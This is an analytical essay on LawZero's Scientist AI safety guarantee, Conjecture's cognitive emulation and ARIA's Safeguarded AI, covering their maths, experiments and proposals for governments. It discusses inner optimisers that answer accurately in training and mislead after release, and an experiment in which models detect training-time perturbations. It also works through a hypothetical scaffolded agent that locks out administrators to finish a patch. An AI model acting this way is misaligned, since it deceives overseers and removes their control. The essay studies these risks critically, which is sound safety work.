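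Go also shows why rarity isn't enough. Winning play is very rare among random moves, yet developers have trained programs that beat the best human players. Rarity protects people only if training doesn't lead towards the rare cases, so the theorem also needs *C*_bad.

The argument also has to work for accurate Predictors. Bengio asked 80,000 Hours, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" and answered that there wasn't much. Almost all random networks are useless and have a high loss, but *R*_shell also covers the extremely rare ones that happen to predict well, and these would be far more capable of harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need a stronger claim that holds for these networks too. They have a general argument for it but haven't established it for any specific scenario.

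Their general argument treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each independent way the errors can vary. Suppose there are a million dimensions, of which 10,000 are relevant to the harm, and that a Predictor is dangerous if at least 10% of its total squared error lies in those 10,000. If every direction is equally likely, the average share of squared error in those dimensions is 1%, and the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰.

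The dangerous fraction depends heavily on how many independent ways errors can vary. If there were only 100, one of them relevant to the harm, the fraction would be roughly 1 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues accept that harmful errors can also be much less rare if they lie in "flat" directions, where a Predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. Nobody has measured how many independent directions a trained Predictor's errors would have, or how flat the harmful ones would be.

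### Many errors with one cause

A network uses the same parameters for every query, so its errors often have a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, and that it therefore misjudges every reply that encourages such dependence. This changes the dangerous fraction as follows:

| Errors that the harm requires | Dangerous fraction if errors are independent | Dangerous fraction with the common cause |
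|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

With the common cause, a harm that requires 10,000 errors is no less likely than one that requires five. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a single network's answers are much less separate than those programs. An *R*_shell of 1 in 1,000 also leaves very little room for training to make things worse, since a *C*_bad of 10 would limit the chance of a dangerous Predictor to 1%, and a *C*_bad of 1,000 would give no guarantee.

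The table's first row covers harms that need only one error, such as releasing the recipe for a deadly toxin. The rarity of errors gives little protection against these harms, whether or not the errors share a common cause. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, unless the mistake is very large. For harms like those in the first row, the guardrail depends on its margin, and therefore on knowing δ.

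A user could probably come to harm even if the guardrail caught one harmful reply in 100, so it is a weak defence that a common cause would have to be very consistent to produce all 10,000 errors. If the cause produced each error with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance of all 10,000 would be only about 10⁻⁴⁴.

Bengio and colleagues have a better argument, that training penalises such a flaw. They require the training loss to give substantial weight to questions about harm. The loss also penalises inconsistency, and a false belief about emotional dependence would conflict with related evidence, such as clinical studies. Predictors with the flaw should therefore have a higher loss than similar ones without it.

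The difference may be small, though. Suppose 1% of the training weight goes to questions about harm, 1% of that weight goes to questions about emotional dependence, and the flawed Predictor's answers to those questions are wrong by 10 percentage points. If the loss is the average squared error, the flaw adds only as much loss as an error of 0.1 percentage points on every query would. A developer could easily mistake such a low loss for excellent accuracy. Giving more weight to questions about emotional dependence would help, but the developer would have to know in advance that the Predictor was likely to answer them badly.

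### Whether training could favour dangerous Predictors

The case for a small *C*_bad depends on consequence-invariant training. If nothing rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors over safe ones with the same loss. It could still favour them by accident, for example if dangerous Predictors lie in regions where training makes faster progress.

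"Small" is relative here. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of *C*_bad to grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of independent errors that the harm requires. With 10,000 errors, *C*_bad could be around *e*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴³⁴³. This would be harmless if *R*_shell were below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, as in the geometric example, but disastrous if *R*_shell were 1 in 1,000. The claim that training is safe therefore depends on dangerous Predictors being extraordinarily rare at the start.

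Bengio told 80,000 Hours that adding random noise during training was one of the conditions that would help secure the guarantee. The paper more cautiously suggests that noise might reduce *C*_bad by making accidental concentration on dangerous Predictors less likely, but says this effect needs theoretical and experimental study.

A well-known objection is that training might create an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues a goal nobody trained it to pursue. To predict what people will do, a Predictor has to model how they plan and deceive, so it would probably contain components that can represent plans and deception. The worry is that such a component could come to control the Predictor's own answers.

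Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. They argue that, to cause harm, an inner optimiser would have to either reveal its aims in the Explainer's reasoning, where people could find them, or produce a long pattern of coordinated errors, which the theorem already covers. This is algebraically correct, but a single inner optimiser could produce all 10,000 errors, which makes it a common cause. The reply therefore doesn't answer the objection, which becomes one about the sizes of *R*_shell and *C*_bad.

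An inner optimiser that could recognise training might also avoid the penalty for its errors by answering accurately during training and misleading people only after release. The design makes this harder because the Predictor has no memory between queries, so it should give the same answer to the same query in training and in use. But a guardrail's queries may include a history of earlier ones, which could reveal that the system is in use.

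The processing inside a network might provide another clue. In an experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and others disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models read a particular sentence. They either switched off some of the activity, as developers do in the training technique dropout, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model is in use. They then asked the models to identify either the sentence or the kind of disturbance.

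The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. All could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to distinguish dropout from noise when given examples. One model, Qwen3-32B, could distinguish them to some extent without examples, and became more accurate as the disturbance grew stronger.

A model might therefore be able to recognise when it is being trained, even if the text it reads contains no clue. The experiment doesn't show that models use this ability to behave differently, and it involved ordinary language models rather than a Scientist AI Predictor. But it gives LawZero a reason to check that its own training method doesn't leave such a signal.

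### Knowledge that the answers leave out

Eliciting latent knowledge is harder with finite compute. Bengio's assurance that the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie holds only as data and compute increase without limit. A Predictor trained with finite compute might confidently give a wrong answer even when another part of the network contains the information needed to correct it.

Suppose a guardrail checks an order for laboratory chemicals. The network has learned to recognise a combination that usually precedes an attempt to make a weapon, but it can't put this pattern into words, so the Explainer never mentions it. The Predictor estimates a risk of 0.4%, and the guardrail allows the order. Auditors who read the explanation would find nothing wrong with it.

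Bengio and colleagues concede that they only partly solve this problem. They argue that their safety result doesn't need a complete solution, because a hidden process would still have to produce coordinated errors to cause a large harm. This argument also relies on *R*_shell and *C*_bad, and it gives no protection in the chemical example, where a single error could be enough.

At the 2025 talk, an audience member asked which part of the research might be hardest. Bengio named the risk that the Predictor's statements would drift from their ordinary meanings. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't "completely rule out" the possibility.

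Bengio suggested testing whether the Predictor uses words the same way as a normal language model. Such a test could catch gross misunderstandings but would be less useful for subtle ones, because Scientist AI is meant to disagree with a language model when people commonly say false things.

### Looking for evidence against the bound

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate *R*_shell or *C*_bad in practice. They propose a falsification protocol, a procedure that could show that a claimed value of *R*_shell is too low:

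1. Create many networks with independent random parameters, and measure their losses.
2. Carry out many independent training runs, and measure the losses of the resulting Predictors.
3. Search for dangerous Predictors in narrow loss bands, especially those in which training tends to end.
4. If a band contains many dangerous Predictors, reject the claim that *R*_shell is small.

Suppose LawZero claimed that a training run had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, and testers found two dangerous ones in 100 independent runs. If the claim were true, the chance of finding two or more would be less than 0.5%, so the result would be strong evidence against the claim. The tests wouldn't show which factor LawZero had underestimated. *R*_shell might be larger than it thought, or training might have increased the dangerous fraction more than it expected.

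Finding no dangerous Predictors would be much weaker evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 clean runs would support only a limit of about 3%, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. Few organisations could afford to train even ten large models for this purpose. The testers would also have to recognise every dangerous Predictor, including any that behaved well in tests. Bengio and colleagues accept that such experiments can refute the claim that *R*_shell is small but can't certify it without further arguments.

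Estimating *R*_shell separately is even harder. Supporting a value of 10⁻⁶ in one band would take about three million random networks from that band, and random networks almost never have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest using physicists' methods for estimating how common rare states are. They also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each training step so that training samples many networks instead of settling on one.

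Red-teamers who search hard enough may find 1,000 dangerous Predictors in a band, but this doesn't show that the dangerous fraction is large unless they also know how many safe ones they passed over. A refutation therefore requires representative sampling as well as a list of failures.

The appendix also suggests a test for *C*_bad. Researchers could take Predictors with similar losses and see whether information available during training, such as the size of the parameter updates, helps predict which ones are dangerous. If it does, training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

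All these tests need a way to decide whether a Predictor is dangerous, but the formal definition uses the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate for the real world. Researchers could start with a small simulated world where they can calculate the posterior exactly, then measure *R*_shell and *C*_bad and see how they change with network size. If they found that the dangerous fraction shrinks quickly as networks grow, the sparsity argument would be much more convincing, though it might still fail for networks that reason in natural language.

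### Starting from existing models

Fine-tuning an existing language model would be much cheaper than training a Predictor from scratch, but it would undermine the case for a small *R*_shell. That case assumes training starts from random networks, whereas a language model has already learned to imitate people who lie and seek power. The algebra would still work, but if, say, one in ten of the possible starting models were dangerous, even a *C*_bad of 10 would remove the guarantee.

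Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning would lose the mathematical guarantee but would "probably" be fine. The paper accepts fine-tuned models as experimental evidence that the method improves honesty and reasoning. This is a sensible way to make progress, as long as nobody presents a fine-tuned guardrail as covered by the theorem.

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, to see whether the new method makes models more honest without making them less capable. In the second, they would fine-tune a larger model, preferably one that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning, and measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues.

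Early work has revealed a problem with measuring capability. Bengio reported that most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, score lower on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget things it has learned. A lower score after Scientist AI training wouldn't necessarily be caused by the new training objective, so LawZero will need a comparison with models fine-tuned on ordinary data.

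In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the experiment on dropout and noise but no results from a trained Predictor. The list may be incomplete, since it also left out the July safety paper. The gambling-machine experiments of 2024 tested rules for a guardrail, not a Predictor trained on language. In July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which it described as essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

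## Whether non-agentic and bounded systems are an end or a bridge to safe agents

A Predictor that met all of LawZero's conditions would still only answer questions, while the largest AI companies are building systems that act. People could stop at the Predictor and build no powerful agents, or they could use it to supervise agents that others build. They could also treat it as a bridge to a safe agent, either by having it help design one or by turning it into one. They would face the same choice with bounded and certified systems.

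Non-agentic and bounded systems need different evidence for different uses. Stopping at such systems is safe only while nobody else builds a dangerous agent. Using one to supervise agents is safe only if it detects what they are doing. Using one as a bridge to a safe agent requires evidence about that agent, and evidence about the Predictor may not be enough.

### What each agenda is for

LawZero's emphasis has changed. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* listed three uses for Scientist AI: speeding up scientific research, guarding against unsafe agents, and helping people build superintelligent AI more safely. Its conclusion favoured stopping, at least for now, and urged developers to focus on general systems "that are not fully-formed agents".

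The 2025 Scientist AI paper left open whether anyone could design a superintelligent agent and be assured it was safe. It proposed that scientists investigate this with help from Scientist AI rather than an untrustworthy agent, which might slip a hidden flaw into the design. Part of the motive was that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to protect them from a rogue one. If the investigation found that no such agent was possible, the conclusion would be not to build superintelligent agents.

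By April 2026, Bengio's planned next step after the guardrail was an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that he could have communicated better, because he had focused on predictors without goals when the world was demanding agents. This was at most a partial reversal, since Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, had already described non-agentic AI as a possible path to safe agents. But Wiblin, who conducted the 2026 interview, writes that before the extension to agents, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that "the world wants agents".

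Bengio sees supervision as a way to gain time. The 2025 paper required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. In the interview, Bengio expected a guardrail to need less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm, but he accepted that the agent could outwit a much less intelligent one. Training an equally capable guardrail would roughly double the cost of computing, and Bengio said that even then the guardrail "isn't the full answer".

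Cognitive emulation is also a bridge. Conjecture calls it a "useful step towards a full alignment solution", because bounded systems would speed up the research needed to align superintelligence. These systems could be agents, because boundedness limits what a system can do but doesn't prevent it from pursuing a goal its user sets.

This bridge has a problem with scale. Suppose aligning superintelligence would take 1,000 human researchers 50 years. To finish within a year, Conjecture would need the equivalent of at least 50,000 researchers. It could get them by running many fast copies of a human-level system, but speed and copying are the reasons to doubt that staying within the human range is a real limit. Conjecture also wants researchers to learn all they can about alignment from existing systems before anyone builds more capable ones, but competitors might not wait that long.

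ARIA's 2024 plan was the most ambitious proposal for a bridge to safe agents, since it aimed to make superhuman agents safe to release within 15 years. The certified systems meant to make this possible would themselves have been limited agents. A grid controller, for example, chooses its actions to keep the grid stable. Now that ARIA has dropped the aim, the programme has a clearer role in defending against other people's agents than in producing safe superhuman ones.

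### Why people may not stop at tools

A tool AI gives people information or advice and leaves the action to them. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more economically useful than tools and would also become more intelligent.

The economic argument is that involving people adds expense and delay. Suppose a company makes 10,000 small decisions a day with an AI's advice, and an employee spends one minute approving each. The company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days for the approvals alone. A competitor whose AI acts directly saves those salaries and acts a minute sooner each time. If the 21 employees approve almost everything, the company already has an agent in practice, and the approval step mostly adds salaries and delay.

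Agents can also learn faster because they choose what to observe. Suppose a glue sets only above a certain temperature, and an oven has 1,000 settings. An AI that chooses each test can halve the range every time and find the lowest setting that works in ten tests. An AI that sees the results of randomly chosen tests has to wait until they include both that setting and the one just below it, which takes about 1,500 tests on average.

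LawZero has a good answer to part of this. A predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty, a quantity called information gain, and people can decide which to run. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a 90% chance of a positive result and the other 10%. The experiment would remove about 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty between them. If both theories gave the same chance, it would remove none. The 2025 paper proposes training a generator to suggest informative experiments and using a guardrail to reject dangerous ones.

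Requiring approval for each action works well in a laboratory where an experiment takes a week and approval takes a minute, but less well for software, where an agent might try thousands of things in an hour. Bengio suggests that the Predictor could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. That would reduce the disadvantage, though somebody would still have to run those agents.

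K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions whether general ability has to come from a general agent. Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, some of which develop new services. To plan a railway, one service could survey the land, another could estimate costs and a third could check the design. None would need a goal that lasted beyond its task.

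Drexler's argument shows that people can want automation without wanting an agent with lasting goals. A company doesn't need such an agent to pay its invoices, for example. But a single agent may be cheaper than many services that have to pass information to each other, and services that run in a loop may together behave like an agent that nobody meant to build. The second concern extends Alfour's worry about tools and notes to a whole economy.

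Gwern's essay better predicted what companies would build. According to the 2025 paper, leading companies were increasingly focused on general agents, and competition favored autonomy. Drexler gives more reason to hope that people could settle for less than general agents. The 2025 paper accepts that narrow agents, such as the software in a self-driving car, might be safe enough if their knowledge and range of actions were limited. Stopping at narrow agents seems more realistic than stopping at pure predictors, but either would require a way to prevent others from going further.

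### How a predictor becomes an agent

Stopping is also fragile because people can turn a predictor into an agent with very little code. The 2025 paper divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). A person with locked-in syndrome may have great intelligence and strong wishes but has no affordances. LawZero wants Scientist AI to have great intelligence, few affordances and no goals. A scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, can supply the missing goals and affordances.

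*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose that an online shop's servers have a security flaw, and the owner wants it fixed by morning without closing the shop. The scaffold could work like this:

1. A language model suggests some actions.
2. The scaffold asks the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve the owner's goal, and how likely it is to cause harm, such as a leak of customers' data.
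3. The scaffold discards every action with an estimated risk above 1% and picks the one that is most likely to succeed.
4. The scaffold carries out that action, records the result in a log and includes the log in its next questions.

The Predictor might give these estimates:

| Action | Chance of success | Estimated risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 3% |
| Patch one server at a time | 85% | 0.5% |
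| Patch every server at once | 92% | 4% |
| Lock out the administrators, then patch one server at a time | 97% | 0.6% |

The scaffold locks out the administrators so that they can't interrupt the work. Suppose the posterior risk of this action is really 8%, since nobody could respond to an attack during the night. The Predictor has no goal and has made one ordinary mistake, but the whole system has taken control away from people to finish its task, which is the kind of behaviour LawZero wants to prevent.

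### Where the guarantee stops

In step 2 the Predictor does what LawZero designed it to do, so any guarantee about its estimates still holds. The guarantee for the whole system no longer applies from step 3, because the theorem in the July 2026 paper is about a system that either releases the Predictor's answer or withholds it. Bengio and colleagues also require the scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as calibration and estimated safety. Success at a user's goal is not among their examples, and they leave "richer and more capable forms of agency" to future work.

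Step 4 also weakens the protection that comes from the Predictor having no memory between queries. The log serves as memory, so the system can pursue a plan over many rounds. The 2025 paper explains that one would convert Scientist AI into an agent by feeding outputs and new observations back into the next query. It lists such a loop among the dangers a guardrail should address, and warns that a user could create one by accident.

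Choosing the best action from a long list also makes rare mistakes matter more. Suppose one suggestion in a million is a harmful shortcut that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe, and that such a shortcut always looks more likely to succeed than anything else. If the language model makes 1,000 suggestions, the scaffold has about a 0.1% chance of choosing a harmful shortcut. With a million suggestions, the chance is about 63%, even if no one is attacking the guardrail.

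The guardrail's comparison with silence is also a problem because it treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice. Doing nothing about the security flaw carries a 3% risk, so an action with a 2.9% risk would count as an improvement, even though patching one server at a time carries a risk of only 0.5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a guardrail for actions needs a conservative default. Here, the default could be to patch one server at a time, but somebody would have to identify a suitable default for every kind of task.

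Even a guardrail that used the exact posterior could allow dangerous actions if its definition of harm were incomplete. If the owner defined harm as a data leak or financial loss but forgot loss of control, the guardrail would allow an action that locked out the administrators without causing either, and by that definition it would be correct. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their own definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but omissions are more dangerous with an agent, because it searches among the actions the definition permits.

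LawZero could try to stop users from building such loops. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might be safe if users could ask only about facts and couldn't ask how agents would behave. These rules would block "What would an expert hacker do in my position?" but allow "Will the shop be open tomorrow if I install this patch?", and a scaffold can choose its actions by asking only questions like the second. A second copy of Scientist AI would filter out dangerous queries, though it might miss a dangerous plan if each query looked harmless.

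### The agent that Bengio proposes

Bengio's extension would build a similar loop on purpose. The system would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and those estimates would determine its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The 2025 paper described a closely related loop as a form of misuse, but LawZero would train the policy and the guardrail together, as parts of one network.

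Joint training is meant to keep the policy from learning to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. A policy trained separately with reinforcement learning may learn which harmful actions the guardrail fails to recognise. Bengio would instead train the two together so that the policy isn't "over-optimised in places where the guardrail is uncertain". In the shop example, the policy would learn not to lock out the administrators if the guardrail's estimate for that action had a wide margin of error.

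Checking for uncertainty would help, but only up to a point. Suppose it catches 99% of the harmful shortcuts that the guardrail would otherwise miss. The chance of choosing one from a million suggestions then falls from 63% to about 1%, but it returns to 63% if the search covers 100 million suggestions. The designers therefore also have to limit how hard the policy searches, which could make the agent less capable than its competitors.

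It is also unclear how well the argument about training carries over to agents. The Predictor's training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, but people value an agent for its effects. Bengio answers that the policy can learn from a record of past actions and their results, whoever took them, without being rewarded for its own success. He compares this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system uses its accumulated experience to work out what to do.

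That would remove one source of hidden goals. But the 2025 paper warned that if people asked Scientist AI for plans of action, dangerous subgoals could return "even without a formal reward function". Choosing plans that are likely to succeed might have much the same effect as maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to achieve safely, the system might also find a loophole in its safety rules.

Very ambitious goals are a particular problem because they depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose a user asks the agent to double a company's profits by tomorrow without harming anyone. A sound plan has a one in a million chance of achieving both, and a reckless plan has a one in ten million chance. If the Predictor overestimates the reckless plan's chance by just 0.001 percentage points, that plan looks ten times better than the sound one. The 2025 paper proposes rejecting requests with very improbable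 premises, especially if harm could result. This seems wise, but some users would want an agent that accepted such requests.

In April 2026 Bengio said that the agent, like the Predictor, would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a difficult and harmful goal. The paper that followed in July doesn't establish this for the agent. It excludes agentic scaffolds and deployments in which several Predictors interact, and it leaves safety cases for such scaffolds to future work. In September, *AI Safety* recommended combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system, which is sensible engineering advice but doesn't extend the theorem to an agent.

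Bengio expects a competitive agent to need about as much computing power as the leading models, which he said was beyond his "little nonprofit". Companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay for it.

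## What the end states require of governments and competitors

Even if somebody paid for a safe agent, a guarantee about it wouldn't cover agents that other people built without one. Suppose 20 developers run powerful AI systems. Nineteen use a method that limits each system's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.01% a year, and the last uses a method that leaves a 5% chance. The overall chance of a catastrophe is about 5.2% a year. If the nineteen made their systems perfectly safe, it would fall only to 5%.

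The agendas therefore make assumptions about governments and competitors as well as about research:

| | Scientist AI | Cognitive emulation | Safeguarded AI (2024 plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Developers have to show independent scientists that a system is safe | Governments hold back faster methods | The public helps set limits on risk, and deployment requires a certificate |
| Coordination | A coalition of governments, and eventually a wider treaty | Competitors don't build superintelligence first | Rivals agree to use superhuman AI only in certified systems |
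| Time | A guardrail soon, but an agent may take years | Longer than competitors need, because the method is slower | Less than 15 years |
| Computing power | For an agent, about as much as a leading model | Small models for most tasks, and ideally a new language model that Conjecture couldn't afford | Frontier models, plus a search for proofs |
| Commercial value | Customers pay for reliability | Customers pay for predictable systems | More than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn |

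The two numbers in the last column come from a mathematical model of the race to build advanced AI.

### ARIA's model of the race

An appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) treats the AI race as a game between two players, who could be rival companies or countries. A player who chooses "safe design" uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period is over. A player who chooses "mainstream" builds unconstrained AI immediately. The winner's AI shapes what happens to both players.

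An accident is worth 0 to both players. Winning with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1. ARIA chose these values for the rest of the model:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | 50% |
| Chance of an accident with a safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance that a safe design beats a mainstream rival | 5% |
| Share of the winner's value that the loser keeps, with mainstream AI | 10% |
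| Share of the winner's value that the loser keeps, with a safe design | 99% |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 5.33% |

If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The discount rate was the US interest rate at the time, and ARIA considered 50% the least confident estimate of the accident risk.

A safe design is worth less than mainstream AI because the players have to wait for most of the benefits. If they wait *T* years and meanwhile earn a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn, the safe design is worth:

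α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here γ is 1/1.0533, the present value of £1 received in a year's time. In the scenario ARIA hoped a successful programme would bring about, *T* is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%. Then γ¹⁰ is 0.595, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. Most of α comes from the period after the ten years.

The players can then expect the following:

- If both choose safe design, accidents are rare and the loser keeps almost everything, so each expects about 0.66.
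- If one switches to mainstream alone, that player has a 95% chance of winning and then a 50% chance of avoiding an accident, which is worth 0.475. The small chance of losing to a safe design adds 0.03, for a total of about 0.51.
- The player who stays with safe design expects 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.05, from losing to a rival who avoids an accident. The small chance of winning adds 0.03, for a total of 0.08.
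- If both choose mainstream, each has a 50% chance of avoiding an accident, and then an even chance of getting 1 or 0.1. This is worth about 0.28.

If both players have chosen safe design, switching alone lowers a player's payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. If both have chosen mainstream, switching alone lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. A game with these two equilibria is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both players to defect.

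### Why agreement needs a deadline

ARIA concluded that players could agree to follow its plan if it took less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. This is because, in the model, both players will stay with safe design only if doing so is worth more to each than being the only one to switch. That requires 0.99α to be at least 0.475 + 0.05α, so α has to be at least about 0.51.

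| Years of waiting | Value in the meantime | Both safe | Switching alone | Both mainstream | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | An agreement can hold |
| 13 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | An agreement can just hold |
| 15 | 5% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Both would prefer an agreement, but each gains by breaking it |
| 30 | 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Both prefer to race |

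ARIA thought that people saw the situation in 2024 as the one in the bottom row, and hoped its programme would lead them to see it as the one in the second row. The third row shows that ARIA's two conditions are slightly too loose, because with 5% of the value in the meantime, an agreement can hold for 14 years but not 15.

The length of the wait matters much more than the value certified systems provide in the meantime. At an annual discount rate of 5.33%, a benefit 13 years away is worth about half as much as the same benefit today. Mainstream AI offers roughly a 50% chance of getting the full benefit now, so waiting 13 years for it is about equally attractive. An agreement could therefore last 13 years even if certified systems provided nothing in the meantime, and only about a year longer if they provided 5% of the full benefit.

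The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. In the ten-year case, an agreement holds only if they put the accident risk above about 34%. If they put it at 10%, switching alone is worth 0.89, more than the 0.66 from cooperating. The threshold is lower for more patient players. At a discount rate of 1%, which ARIA also considered, an accident risk of about 9% is enough.

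The assumption that a safe winner would share nearly everything is just as important. If the loser kept only 10%, as with mainstream AI, each player in the ten-year case would get 0.36 from cooperating and 0.48 from switching alone, so the agreement would collapse even though the technology was just as safe.

Even in a stag hunt, each player has to trust the other. In the ten-year case, a player should choose safe design only if the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. In the 13-year case, that threshold rises to 87%. If the rival is actually five developers, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%.

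ARIA could therefore have demonstrated a certified controller perfectly without producing an agreement. The model shows which beliefs would have to change, but not that a research programme could change them. By May 2026, ARIA thought timely consensus had become less likely.

### Deciding on risks and checking certificates across borders

Parties that agree to use only certified systems must also agree on what a certificate should guarantee. In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for research on how diverse groups could decide this together.

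It suggested adapting the risk curves that regulators use for nuclear power and aviation. These curves limit how often accidents may happen according to how many people they kill. For example, a society might accept an accident that kills at least one person once in 100 years, but one that kills at least 100 people only once in 100,000 years. Suppose an AI controller would cause, on average, one accident every 200 years that kills one person and one every 50,000 years that kills 500. It would meet the first limit but exceed the second. Using these curves corrects a fault in ARIA's sample specification, which treated harm to one person the same as harm to a million.

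People would still disagree about where to draw the curve. ARIA asked for bargaining methods that could combine irreconcilable goals and attitudes to risk, and for decision-making rules that an AI developer could write into its bylaws. It funded six teams, including one led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick that is studying how to combine people's safety preferences, and another studying AI that follows the law. Such methods might work for a power company and its customers, but it is much less clear that the United States and China would accept the result of a voting rule on how much risk of catastrophe to run.

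ARIA also planned to make its software a "global assurance mechanism". A developer in one country would submit a certificate, and people in another would run the same proof checker to confirm that the system complied with internationally agreed rules. They wouldn't have to trust the developer or its government. ARIA wanted the software to be open source because a patchwork of patents and proprietary code would have made it harder for everyone to use.

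Developers may not want to share a model with foreign rivals so that the rivals can check its certificate. Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang lead an ARIA-funded project on verifying safety while preserving privacy. If it succeeds, a developer could prove that a system meets a specification without revealing how the system works.

However, a certificate is evidence only about a disclosed system. A country could certify nine systems and secretly train a tenth. To detect the tenth, the parties would need other evidence, such as data centre inspections or records from the chips. The platform could make it very difficult to cheat on a declared system, but what matters in the game is whether the rival is building mainstream AI at all.

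### Bengio's proposals for governments

Scientist AI would need different checks, because nobody can issue a proof certificate for the Predictor. Its guarantee depends on how developers trained it, so inspectors would need access to the training code and data.

Bengio wants governments to require developers to convince independent scientists that a system is safe. He told 80,000 Hours that governments are reluctant to regulate because they fear helping foreign competitors, and that a safe and competitive method would make regulation much easier. He also suggests using legal liability to make safety profitable, and says companies shouldn't use untrusted AI to design its successors.

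Technical success would help bring about political success, but Bengio doesn't expect it to be enough. A user could remove the guardrail, or a small group could use an honest and obedient system to build a dictatorship. The guarantee covers only harm that the AI causes by pursuing its own aims, not harm that people use it to cause. Bengio now thinks extreme concentration of power is probably a more likely outcome than loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the latter.

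He therefore proposes a treaty under which countries that develop advanced AI would do so safely, not use it to dominate others, and share its benefits. Sharing the benefits would make winning less important, as does ARIA's assumption that the loser keeps 99%.

Governments would jointly fund the most advanced systems, possibly working with companies, and no single government would control those systems. Bengio would start with a group of perhaps ten democracies and hopes to extend it to the whole world. Because members wouldn't fully trust each other, he wants governments to pay for research on verifying compliance, perhaps through changes to software or chips.

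Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), including Bengio, develop a similar idea in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They address "bridge powers", countries that could act together before AI becomes a contest between two superpowers, and cite CERN and Airbus as precedents. Neither precedent is a close match. A coalition developing AI might have much less time than Airbus, which had years to catch up with its American competitors, and its members would have to share something with far more military value than CERN's physics laboratory.

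Support for a middle-power coalition rests on more than hopes for Scientist AI. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy experts who met in Ottawa wanted middle powers to shape the rules together, and that some privately doubted that the US was acting in good faith on AI safety. A coalition without the US and China couldn't stop the leading developers in those countries, but it could build a safer alternative and bargain with access to it, which is how Bengio thinks smaller powers could gain influence.

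Wiblin objected that 20 governments could oppress the rest of the world or their own citizens, whereas a company at least has no army. Bengio answered that the founding treaty would need a clear mission and commitments, and that one bad member would find it harder to corrupt ten governments than a single one. This is a reasonable argument against giving one state control, but a weaker answer to the danger that all ten would find the same abuse convenient, such as using the system to monitor their citizens.

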